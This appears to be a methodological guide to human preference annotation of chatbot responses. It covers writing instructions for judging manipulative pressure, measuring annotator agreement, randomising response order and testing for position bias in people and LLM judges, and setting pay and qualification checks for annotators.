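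Annotators who compare responses don't write anything, so they can't copy a phrase in this way, but they might still learn to look for whatever the examples have in common. If every manipulative example contains a false deadline, annotators could overlook a response that uses guilt instead. In Chiang and Lee's study, workers marked 45% of the words in film reviews when the examples had long marked phrases, and 36% when the examples had single marked words. Adding examples did not make workers agree more.

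Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, and suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool. That works well for writing tasks but is riskier in a prescriptive study, because annotators who see different examples might understand the definition differently. A fixed set that covers several kinds of manipulation seems safer. It should include borderline pairs, such as a blunt but accurate warning next to a friendly response that invents a deadline, with a sentence on which one counts as manipulative and why. In a descriptive study, examples with correct answers would steer annotators away from their own interpretations, so it's better to explain the task with examples about something else.

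### What to ignore

Annotators who judge overall quality often disagree about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied human preferences in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers then sorted a sample of these disagreements by likely cause.

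| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response is | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing style | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These are some of the ten causes Zhang and colleagues used, and a pair can have several. They inferred the causes from the texts. Three of them classified the same pairs and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, length is by far the most common cause in both datasets.

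Annotators judging overall quality can reasonably disagree about length, since some users want more detail than others. For manipulation, length is mostly a distraction, so the instructions should tell annotators to ignore length and formatting unless they are part of how a response applies pressure (for instance, by repeating the same plea five times). The instructions also need a rule for *truncation*, when a response breaks off because the model reached its length limit. The simplest rule is to judge only the text the model produced.

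Annotators may not be able to ignore length even when the instructions ask them to. Researchers can check afterwards whether annotators chose the longer response more often than the shorter one. If they did, that would be a reason to look at some of those pairs again, but it wouldn't prove that annotators broke the rule, because longer responses might contain more manipulation.

### Conflicts and doubt

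If an instruction has several criteria, they will sometimes favour different responses, for example when Response A contains one serious threat and Response B contains five small appeals to guilt. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes this point about broad principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech, which leave annotators to decide which matters more in a hard case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom *alignment discretion*. It reports that discretion was excessive in two public datasets and that annotators often used it arbitrarily.

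In a prescriptive study, the simplest solution is to give annotators an order of priority. The experts who wrote model responses for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* had to make sure a response was factually accurate before considering its fit with the framework. For manipulation, annotators might compare responses by their most serious behaviour and use the number of behaviours only to break ties. In a descriptive study, researchers want to learn, among other things, how people weigh these factors, so they should ask for an overall impression and leave the weighing to the annotator.

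Annotators also need to know whether to declare a tie, make their best guess or skip the question when they are unsure. Without that instruction, they will probably do different things. Recording how strong each preference is also helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people gave their overall preference between two responses and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The researchers then left slight preferences out of their model tests.

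These people contradicted their own answers about a third of the time, so different people are unlikely to agree much more often on the same question. A more precise question might have made each person more consistent, but some inconsistency would probably remain.

### Higher agreement and a narrower concept

A definition can raise agreement between annotators by replacing a broad concept with a part of it that is easier to recognise. In an extreme case, if researchers defined a manipulative response as one that contains the word "must", annotators would agree almost perfectly and the labels would be useless. A sensible definition can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Researchers can't tell from high agreement whether a definition has this problem, because agreement only shows that annotators applied the instruction in the same way.

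In Chiang and Lee's study, workers given a precise definition marked 21% of the words in film reviews as important, compared with 29% to 38% for workers given vague instructions. They also agreed more about which words were important.

The change also affected the study's conclusions. Chiang and Lee used the workers' marks to score five methods for explaining a model's decisions. Integrated Gradient came first under the precise definition, with a score of 0.47 against 0.42 for the next two, and third under one of the vague instructions. The gaps are small and might not appear if the study were repeated, but a team choosing between these methods could have picked a different one depending on one sentence in its instructions.

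Researchers sometimes conclude too much from agreement between annotators. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 items using a protocol with four criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. The paper cites this as evidence that, under the protocol, the labels are objective and not a matter of taste. That is a fair claim about applying the protocol, but agreement doesn't show whether the four criteria are the right ones.

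One good reply to this worry is that low agreement is no better, because the average of a divided group may not represent anyone's view. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) write in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for *validity*, which is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. This reply is right about prescriptive studies but weaker for descriptive ones, where people may disagree because they have different opinions.

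Another reply is that in a prescriptive study the definition *is* the concept. A company that enforces its own policy doesn't need to capture what everyone else means by "hateful". I agree, as long as the company describes its results in terms of the policy. The argument fails if the company announces that its model "is not hateful", because readers will understand the word in its ordinary sense.

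Instructions can also raise agreement without narrowing the concept. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes *noise*, which is disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, inattention and mistakes, from *signal*, which is disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. If annotators stop penalising responses that break off early, they agree more, and the concept of manipulation stays as broad as before.

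The prescriptive group in Röttger and colleagues' study did not reach its high agreement by calling almost nothing hateful. A definition that strict would raise raw agreement, because nearly every answer would be "no", but the agreement values imply that the more common label made up roughly 80% of answers in all three groups. The prescriptive group might still have called different posts hateful than the other groups did, which anyone can check because Röttger and colleagues published the labels.

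Some disagreement in a descriptive study may not reflect real differences of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real view, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Asking annotators a few questions twice would help researchers tell stable opinions from guesses.

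The best way to check that a definition still fits the concept is to compare the answers of people who were given it with other answers. Researchers can ask a second group the same question in plain words, without the definition, and measure how often the two groups' majorities choose the same response. They can also include a few pairs where almost everyone would agree on the answer. If people using the definition get these pairs wrong, the definition has lost part of the concept, even if kappa is high.

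### Piloting and revising

It is hard to predict how people will misread an instruction, so researchers should try it out on a small scale first. Klie and colleagues recommend working in cycles:

1. The researchers or other experts annotate a small batch with as many difficult cases as possible, and revise the instructions.
2. People like the intended annotators do the same task using only the written instructions.
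3. The researchers measure agreement, read the cases that caused disagreement and ask the annotators for feedback.
4. They revise the instructions and repeat the test with a new batch until the quality is good enough.
5. If a revision changes what earlier answers meant, they have the earlier batches annotated again.

The second step matters because experts rely on knowledge that isn't in the instructions. Two colleagues who have discussed manipulation for months may agree perfectly even if nobody else understands the instructions.

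Annotators' reasons help explain a disagreement, but they can be unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Someone who misses the swap may also misremember why she made her original choice. It is better to ask for a short reason right after each choice, and to look for reasons that several people give independently.

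Researchers have to decide why annotators disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotators. If a response is ambiguous, the pair should be replaced, and if an instruction is unclear, it should be revised. Annotators might also differ because some made a mistake, which training can fix, or because they hold different opinions, which a descriptive study should keep.

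Here is an invented example. A team wants to know how ordinary users experience pressure from chatbots, and begins with a single line: "Which response is more pushy?" Ten people compare 20 pairs of responses about moving house, and they split six to four or five to five on nine of them. The reasons they give suggest these changes:

| What people disagreed about | Pairs | Change to the instruction | What should happen |
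|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a long list of reasons is pushy | 2 | Ignore length | Disagreement disappears |
| Whether a response that breaks off is worse | 1 | Judge only the text on the page | Disagreement disappears |
| Whether a blunt "Don't sign that lease" is pushy | 2 | Define pressure and mention bluntness | Most disagreement disappears |
| Whether a reminder of the user's own deadline is pushy | 1 | Say that such reminders don't count | Most disagreement disappears |
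| Which response to pick when neither is pushy | 1 | Add a "neither" option | People agree on "neither" |
| Whether "You deserve better than this" is pressure or support | 2 | None | Disagreement remains |

The revised instruction reads:

> Which response puts more pressure on the user to follow its advice? Pressure means trying to get someone to act by means other than reasons, such as rushing or shaming them. Even friendly advice can include pressure, and bluntness alone doesn't count. Reminding users of a deadline they mentioned is not pressure. Ignore length and formatting, and judge only the text you can see. If several things in a response bother you, go by your overall impression. If you are unsure, choose the response that would make you feel more pressured. If neither would, choose "neither".

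This combines the two approaches, but the team has decided where each applies. It sets the rules about length, deadlines and bluntness, while annotators decide for themselves how much pressure they feel. Coyne similarly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right approach for each.

To test the revision, the team recruits new people and randomly gives half of them the old question and half the new one. Both groups judge the original 20 pairs and 20 new ones. If people with the new instruction still disagree about bluntness, they may have missed or rejected that sentence, and practice questions might help. If they now agree about "You deserve better than this", the new wording probably determined their answer, so the team is no longer measuring the opinion it wanted to measure.

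The two groups may also choose different winners on the pairs with blunt advice, because in everyday English "pushy" can describe someone who is blunt. In that case, the new question measures something narrower than pushiness. This is fine for a study of pressure, but the team should call it pressure in its report and publish the full instruction so that readers can see what the annotators judged.

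## Randomising the order of responses and testing for position effects

When a team compares a new model with an old one, always showing the new model's response first gives it an advantage, because some annotators skim the second response or click the first button when they can't decide. Clear instructions won't prevent this, because annotators may not notice they are doing it. Researchers therefore randomise the order and check afterwards whether position still affected the choices.

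### Three things to randomise

The most important order to randomise is the position of responses within a question. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) had people compare answers from pairs of small open models. The researchers randomly assigned each answer to option A or option B so that a preference for one option would not favour either model.

The *order of questions* matters because annotators get tired and learn as they go. If everyone answers the questions in the same order, annotators are always most tired when they reach the last ones. A mildly pushy response might also look harmless right after an outrageous one. A separate random order for each annotator spreads these effects over all the questions. Order matters even more if a team plans to stop early. Boubdir and colleagues found that the share of ties among the first questions depended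 on how they had shuffled the list, so they averaged over many shuffles to get a fair baseline.

Assigning questions to annotators at random prevents differences between people from being mistaken for differences between topics. If ten people judge all the medical questions and another ten judge the rest, a difference between topics could really be a difference between the two groups.

Randomising one of these does not randomise the other two. For example, a survey tool's "shuffle questions" setting may leave the responses within each question in their original order.

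### Random order and counterbalancing

In random ordering, the computer draws a new order each time an annotator opens a question. Researchers who use *counterbalancing* instead plan the orders so that each appears equally often. Random ordering can be quite uneven for a single question. If ten annotators see a pair in random order, there is only about a 25% chance that each response comes first exactly five times, and about an 11% chance that the split is eight to two or more uneven.

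Chance imbalances in order matter much less over a whole study. In 400 comparisons, random order will usually put the new model first between 45% and 55% of the time. Even if judges choose the first response regardless of content in one comparison out of ten, putting the new model first 55% of the time instead of 50% raises its win rate by only half a percentage point.

Counterbalancing is more useful when the result of each question matters, for example when researchers score an LLM judge against the majority choice. Three responses have six possible orders, so three annotators can't balance them within one question. If the orders are random, there is a 30% chance that none of the three annotators sees a particular response first. The plan below is a reasonable compromise, where A, B and C are the three models:

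| Question | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | C, B, A | B, A, C |

For each question, each model appears once in every slot, and the two questions together use all six orders. Each question is still not fully balanced, because A comes before B for two of the three annotators on question 1. The team repeats this block for the remaining questions and randomly assigns the orders to annotators. If an annotator drops out, their replacement should get the missing order.

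### What randomising does to a win rate

A simple model shows what random order can and can't fix. Suppose a share q of choices goes to the first slot whatever the responses contain. In the remaining choices, annotators prefer the new model's response with probability p. If that response always comes first, then:

win rate = (1 − q)p + q

Under random order, the new model gets only half of the careless choices:

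win rate = (1 − q)p + q/2

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the new model wins 73% of comparisons if it always comes first, 63% if it always comes second, and 68% if the order is random.

So random order removes the one-sided advantage, but the result is still 2 points below the true 70%. Subtracting one half from both sides of the second formula shows why:

win rate − 1/2 = (1 − q)(p − 1/2)

When the order is randomised, the new model's lead over 50% shrinks by q, the share of comparisons in which annotators pick the first response regardless of quality. Here q is 10%, so the lead falls from 20 points to 18, much as it would if annotators sometimes pressed the wrong button. A fixed order can do more harm, because a model that annotators prefer only 45% of the time would win 50.5% of comparisons if it always came first.

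Counterbalancing has the same effect on the average. Researchers can estimate q because, under this model, it equals a model's win rate in the first slot minus its win rate in the second (73% − 63% = 10%). Dividing the lead of 18 points by 0.9 then recovers the true lead of 20.

Position also affects the choices language models make. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether these models favour model-written text, with every pair shown in both orders. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. The paper describes the net effect as compression towards 0.5, so at the median a true preference of 70% would appear as 62%.

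### How a shared order inflates agreement

Position effects can also make annotators seem to agree when they have no real preference. Suppose two responses are equally good, so p = 0.5. An annotator then picks the first slot with probability (1 + q)/2 and the second with probability (1 − q)/2. If two annotators see the same order, the probability that they agree is:

((1 + q)/2)² + ((1 − q)/2)² = (1 + q²)/2

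If two annotators see opposite orders, they agree with probability (1 − q²)/2, because their careless choices go to different responses. Annotators with independent random orders are equally likely to see the same order or opposite orders, so on average they agree half the time, which is the correct result for people with no preference.

A shared order raises agreement from 50% to only 50.5% when q = 0.1, but to 62.5% when q = 0.5. A chance-corrected measure would not necessarily remove the increase, because annotators still choose each model's responses half the time overall.

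Taking a majority vote increases position bias when all annotators see the responses in the same order. If q = 0.3 and the responses are equally good, each annotator picks the first one 65% of the time, but the majority of three annotators picks it 72% of the time. A team can easily make this mistake by shuffling a spreadsheet once and sending everyone a copy. This randomises the order across questions, but all annotators still see the same order within each question.

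### Position effects in people

The most detailed evidence on best-worst choices comes from a consumer survey. Campbell and Erdem (2015), in *Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys*, asked 616 people in the UK whom they trusted to give accurate information about nanotechnology in food. Each person saw eight sets of five institutions, drawn from a list of 16, and picked the most and least trustworthy in each set. Across the 300 versions of the survey, each institution appeared about 150 times in each position. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions and randomised the order of the sets.

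If position had no effect, each slot would get about 20% of the choices. The actual shares were:

| Slot | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 (bottom) | 18.0% | 21.1% |

People favoured the top two slots when they picked the most trustworthy institution, and slightly favoured the bottom of the list when they picked the least trustworthy. Both patterns are statistically significant, but the tests treat all 4,928 choices of each kind as independent, even though each person made eight of them.

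Campbell and Erdem then fitted statistical models that sort people into groups according to whether the institutions, their positions or both explain their choices. In the best-fitting model, about half of the respondents used position to some extent, and about 22% belonged to groups for which only position mattered. Men were more likely than women to be in these groups (29% compared with 16%).

The model's estimate that position influenced about half of people is compatible with the small differences in the table, because the model counts people as using position even if it affects them only slightly. The top two slots together got 44.9% of the "most trustworthy" choices, compared with the 40% expected if position had no effect. That difference would arise if only about 8% of choices went to those slots regardless of the institution. The model may also overstate the number of people whom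 position influenced. It has no separate group for people who click at random, so they would fit best in a position-only group. The larger of those groups chose almost evenly among the slots, with "most trustworthy" shares from 16% to 24%, which is consistent with random clicking.

The survey is still a good reason not to rely on balancing alone, because the effect appeared in a carefully balanced design. It is weaker evidence about chatbot answers, because the survey listed short institution names vertically, while annotators often read long responses side by side. Other layouts can also produce other patterns. In the 2014 conference version of *Position bias in best-worst scaling surveys*, Campbell and Erdem describe experiments by Dayan and Bar-Hillel on restaurant menus, in which dishes at the top or bottom were up to twice as popular as the same dishes in the middle. In a set of three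 responses, the middle one might have a similar disadvantage.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite tendency in a large dataset of paired model responses. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The response they read last may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Annotators also gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin. The second responses may have been better, but annotators gave these scores while working on the same pair, so position could have affected the scores too. Randomly assigning responses to positions would have ruled out the explanation about stronger models.

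In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested for position effects by showing crowd workers each pair of answers in both orders. They used 25 questions, with 15 pairs of model answers to each. Three workers per question judged every pair in both orders, which gave 750 ordered pairs and 2,250 judgements. The researchers counted a worker as biased on a pair if she chose the same position both times, because that meant she had switched answers when the order changed.

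This happened on 20% of pairs, on average. Someone flipping a coin would choose the first slot both times on 25% of pairs, and the second slot both times on another 25%. The 20% is lower than guessing would produce, so it gives no clear evidence that people favour either slot.

The result from Koo and colleagues doesn't show that people are free of position effects. When each pair is shown in both orders, the net effect is the share of pairs on which people chose the first slot twice minus the share on which they chose the second slot twice. Koo and colleagues report only the larger share for people, 20%, so the net effect could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. It would be 15 points if the other share were 5%, and zero if the other share were also 20%, in which case the workers were inconsistent but favoured neither slot. The workers also saw both versions of a pair in the same task of 30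 comparisons, and some may have remembered their earlier answer.

These studies suggest that position effects in people are usually modest and can favour different slots in different layouts. Researchers therefore can't safely assume a direction in advance or use a value of q from another study to correct their own results.

### How to test for a position effect

To test for position effects, the team should record the position in which each annotator saw each response to every question. They should also save the annotator's ID and the order in which the annotator answered the questions. If one model's response always came first, no analysis can separate the model's quality from the advantage of its position.

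With that record, researchers can count how often annotators chose each slot. Here is an invented example with 300 best-worst choices on balanced sets of three responses:

| Slot | Most manipulative | Least manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 123 | 97 |
| Second | 84 | 92 |
| Third | 93 | 111 |

Without a position effect, each count should be close to 100. A chi-square test measures the total departure from that by squaring each slot's difference from 100, dividing by 100 and adding up the results. The total is 8.3 for the most manipulative choices and 1.9 for the least manipulative ones. With three slots, a value above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5% level, so only the most manipulative choices show evidence of a position effect. It makes sense to test the two kinds of choice separately, as Campbell and Erdem did, because a single test on both could hide the difference.

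The test assumes that all choices are independent, so researchers should also calculate each annotator's share of first-slot choices. If two people clicked the first slot every time, researchers should respond differently than if everyone slightly favoured it.

Small studies can easily miss an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that annotators pick the first of two slots 55% of the time instead of 50%, a study needs nearly 800 independent choices. To detect a rate of 52.5%, it needs more than 3,000. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two model judges on 29 questions. The first response was one judge's majority choice on 21 questions, which is statistically significant, and the other's on 17, which isn't. The paper treats this as an important difference between the judges, but a gap of four questions could easily be due to chance.

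Simple counts also ignore which responses were better. If strong responses happened to come first more often, the first slot will look popular for a good reason. Adding an order term to a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, deals with this. In the version that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, the probability that response i beats response j when i comes first is:

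P(i beats j) = γπ<sub>i</sub> / (γπ<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

Here π<sub>i</sub> and π<sub>j</sub> are the strengths of the two responses, and γ is the advantage of coming first. If γ is 1, there is no position effect, and if it is below 1, the second slot has the advantage. With γ = 1.5, the first of two equally strong responses wins 60% of the time. A response that would win 90% of comparisons without a position effect wins 93% in the first slot and 86% in the second.

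So the order term γ mostly affects close comparisons, whereas the share q in the earlier model was the same for easy and hard ones. The order term is probably more realistic if people choose by position when they are unsure. The 5.1-point lean in Wang and colleagues' data fits this, since 3.7 points came from cases where the overall preference was only slight, though a small difference in quality could produce the same pattern.

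Standard software, such as the R package BradleyTerry2, can fit this model. The package's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) calls the order term a "home advantage", because it works the same way for sports teams. The baseball example in the package's manual codes the home team as 1 and the visitors as 0. For model responses, researchers can code the response shown first as 1 and the other as 0. They should report γ with its confidence interval, not just whether it differs significantly from 1, because a wide interval around 1 does not rule out a substantial effect.

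If annotators also say how strongly they prefer a response, a simpler calculation is available for pairs that people judged in both orders. *AgentLens* (2026) uses it to check a model judge that compares coding agents. Let s(A,B) be the average preference for whichever response comes first when A is first, and s(B,A) the same when B is first. Then:

real difference = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

position effect = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

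Suppose annotators favour A by 1.2 points when it comes first and by 0.6 when it comes second. Then s(A,B) is 1.2 and s(B,A) is −0.6, so the real difference is 0.9 points in A's favour, and coming first adds 0.3 points to a response's margin.

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the reading, so with human annotators it is better to repeat perhaps one question in ten in reverse order. The reversed version should come much later in the session, or on another day, so that people are less likely to remember their first answer.

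### Comparison with LLM judges

The measurements are more precise for LLM judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four judges compare 12 systems with the same baseline on 24 questions, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. In the simple model above, q is therefore 0.086, so a true 70% win rate would be measured as about 68.3% under random order. The advantage from coming first is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, which was 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled presentation order.

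The effect varies widely between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so systems can be ranked wrongly even when the order is balanced. Suppose system X truly beats the baseline 70% of the time and system Y 72%. If position decides none of the comparisons with X but a quarter of those with Y, balanced orders give X 70% and Y only 66.5%, so the weaker system ranks higher. The same could happen with people, for example if they rely on position more when one system's responses are very long.

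The size of the effect also depends on the task and the judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%, a net advantage of almost 11 points for the first slot. The effect was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness, which is a reason to repeat the test for each construct. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a language model ranked five responses at a time, and each slot's share of first places ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4%. Campbell and Erdem found a similar range for people's "most trustworthy" choices among five institutions.

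People may be less biased by position than model judges, but the human results are too uncertain to give a reliable ratio. A clearer difference is that a model judge won't remember its first answer if a developer shows it both orders in separate calls, so there is little reason to test only one.

When researchers compare an LLM judge with people, they should also randomise the order of responses separately for each. If 10% of the people's choices and 40% of the judge's go to the first slot regardless of content, using the same order for both adds 2 percentage points to their agreement.

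## Recruiting, paying and checking annotators

Random order keeps careless choices from favouring one model, but it doesn't make annotators read the responses. Whether they do depends partly on whom researchers recruit, how much time they allow and what they pay. Researchers also need a way to detect annotators who click without reading.

### Working out the pay

Crowdsourcing platforms usually pay a *piece rate*, a fixed amount for each completed task. To set one, researchers run a small pilot, take the median time per task and multiply it by the hourly wage they want to pay. The median works better than the average, which one person can inflate by leaving the page open over lunch. The pilot should use people like the intended annotators, since colleagues already know the instructions and will finish faster.

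Suppose a study has 200 questions, three annotators judge each one, and the median judgement takes 2 minutes. That makes 600 judgements, or 20 hours of work. At $16 an hour, the piece rate is about 53 cents per judgement and the total cost is $320.

The platform then adds its fee. Prolific, a large recruitment platform, charges universities and non-profits a third on top of what participants earn, and companies about 42.9%, according to its help page *What is your pricing?*. The $320 becomes $427 for a university and $457 for a company, plus VAT on the fee in some countries. Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* gives the same $8 minimum for a similar platform, with a recommended rate of $10.

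The $320 doesn't cover the time people spend on the instructions. If each session has 20 questions and 5 minutes of instructions, the study needs 30 sessions of 45 minutes. Each session should pay $12, which comes to $360, or $480 with the academic fee.

Researchers can easily underpay annotators by accident because long responses take longer to read than expected. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, report that annotators took about 180 seconds per comparison. If a team had budgeted 2 minutes and paid 53 cents per comparison, its annotators would earn about $10.60 an hour at that speed, or about $8 if each comparison took 4 minutes.

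Prolific calculates a study's hourly rate from the median time people actually took, so it notices this kind of mistake. If the rate falls below the minimum, researchers have to raise the base payment, and bonuses don't count towards the minimum.

If the piece rate is based on the median time, half of the annotators earn less than the target wage. Times in HREF had a standard deviation of 79 seconds. If the rate assumes 180 seconds, someone who usually needs 259 seconds earns about $11 an hour instead of $16. Some slow annotators are careful readers, so it may be worth basing the rate on a longer time, such as one that three-quarters of the pilot participants stayed under.

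### What published studies paid

Pay rates vary widely even among studies with similar tasks. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Kane and Schubert, 2023) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare chatbot replies. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) had people compare a model that received full prompts with one that received compressed prompts. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024) asked freelancers to rate and rank three explanations of a scientific topic. *PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) asked teachers which of two tutoring conversations was better.

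| Study | Year | Task | Platform | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Schubert | 2023 | Compare two chatbot replies | Mechanical Turk | $8.40 |
| Mu and colleagues | 2023 | Compare two answers | Prolific | $14.35 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2024 | Compare two answers | Prolific | $16 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Rate and rank three explanations | Upwork | $13.50 to $19.30 ($135 for 7 to 10 hours) |
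| Rooein and colleagues | 2026 | Compare two tutoring conversations | Prolific | £9 |

An hourly rate is hard to interpret without the time per judgement. Kane and Schubert's annotators earned 14 cents for a batch of five comparisons, which took them about a minute, or 12 seconds per comparison. That is very little time to read part of a conversation and two replies, then answer two questions. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.21 for one question and 0.23 for the other. Kane and Schubert note that many annotators had no preference, perhaps because several kinds of reply were acceptable, but skimming could also explain the low agreement.

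Reports usually don't say whether the hourly rate is based on planned or actual times, whether it covers reading the instructions, or what rejected candidates earned. The $16 in HREF, for example, applies to the 16 annotators whom the researchers kept, out of 50 who took a qualification test. Mu and colleagues give an estimated total of $141.64, including Prolific's fees, which readers can check against the rate. At the current academic fee, that total would pay for about 7.4 hours of work.

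### Whether higher pay improves the data

In 2009, Mason and Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, meaning that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, a university magazine that interviewed Watts, participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus had no measurable effect, and people who were already doing badly did more bad work.

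How people earned their money made more difference. Mason and Watts got better work for less money with a quota, which pays people only when they finish a set amount of work, than with an equivalent piece rate. This is a reason to pay per session of 20 comparisons instead of per comparison, but a weak one, because an annotator can finish all 20 without reading any of them.

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) also found that the size of a performance bonus had no effect by itself. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, raising the bonus for the second task improved their work, and lowering it made their work worse. So researchers should avoid cutting the bonus between the pilot and the main study if the same people take part in both.

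Other payment schemes have worked better. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw, who compared many ways of motivating workers. Social and psychological incentives made no measurable difference. The two best financial schemes each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other, Bayesian Truth Serum, rewarded answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted.

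Penalizing annotators for disagreeing with each other is a bad idea if researchers want people's own views on what is manipulative. Annotators would guess what others think, and agreement would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Bayesian Truth Serum is safer in principle, because an honest minority answer can still earn money, but it's harder to explain.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelled images for £4.50, and some could earn an accuracy bonus of £3, two-thirds of the base pay. Both the bonus and clearer rules were associated with more accurate labels. The researchers could pay the bonus fairly because they knew the correct labels, but most comparisons of model responses have no correct answer to check against.

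Prolific argues that higher pay improves data. It cites a 2023 study by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik in which higher pay reduced dropouts and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. It also cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) on the lowest wage people will accept, which suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for studies of 30 minutes to avoid attracting only a narrow group. Prolific has an interest in this conclusion because its fee is a percentage of the pay.

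These results can all be true because Mason and Watts looked at how well people worked at different pay rates, while much of the benefit that Prolific describes comes from who signs up and who finishes. Higher pay should therefore help a team recruit and keep a broader group, but it probably won't make a careless annotator careful. Incentives could matter more when annotators compare long model responses, where skimming saves much more time, but none of these experiments involved that task.

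### The ethical case for fair pay

Annotators should earn a decent hourly wage, even if a lower rate would have produced the same answers. If better data were the only reason to pay fairly, Mason and Watts's results would be a reason to pay less.

Researchers owe annotators more than fair pay. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Shmueli and colleagues point out that ethical discussion of crowd work in language research usually covers only working conditions such as pay, although the tasks themselves can harm people. Reading threats and guilt-tripping for an hour could be distressing, especially for someone who has experienced them at home. Researchers should therefore tell annotators what they will read and let them stop without losing money. Prolific doesn't require researchers to pay people who leave a study early, but researchers can send them a bonus.

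In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, faced its second wage lawsuit from a former worker in less than a month. The workers alleged that Scale AI had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. A team that hires annotators through a supplier should ask what the annotators earn per hour, because the supplier's price doesn't show this.

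### Qualification tests

A *qualification test* checks whether people can do the task before they start. For HREF, Lyu and colleagues recruited native English speakers with a university degree and an approval rate above 99% on Prolific. Each candidate compared ten pairs of responses, each with one clearly better response, and had to get at least nine right.

How strict this is depends on how often a candidate gets such pairs right:

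| Share of easy pairs a candidate gets right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two responses) | 1% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

The test keeps out almost everyone who guesses, but it also rejects about a quarter of people who normally get 90% of easy pairs right. That may be acceptable if there are plenty of candidates.

Testing annotators also costs money. If ten questions take 20 minutes, testing 50 people at $16 an hour costs $267, almost as much as the $320 for all the judgements in the earlier example. HREF needed about 350 hours of judging, so a test was a much smaller share of its budget. A small study may do better to put a few check questions in the main task instead of testing people first.

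A long test for candidate annotators should be a separate study, paid at the full rate. Prolific lets researchers pay people they screen out as little as $0.14. That may be reasonable for a question or two, but for a 20-minute test it works out at 42 cents an hour.

### Checks during the work

Someone who passes a test may still lose focus hours later. The annotators in HREF worked for about 22 hours each on average, so researchers would need further checks to notice if someone got tired or bored.

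One common check is an *instructed manipulation check*, an instruction hidden in the text, such as "Choose Response B here, whatever it says". This shows whether an annotator read that line, but experienced annotators may learn to spot such lines without reading the responses properly.

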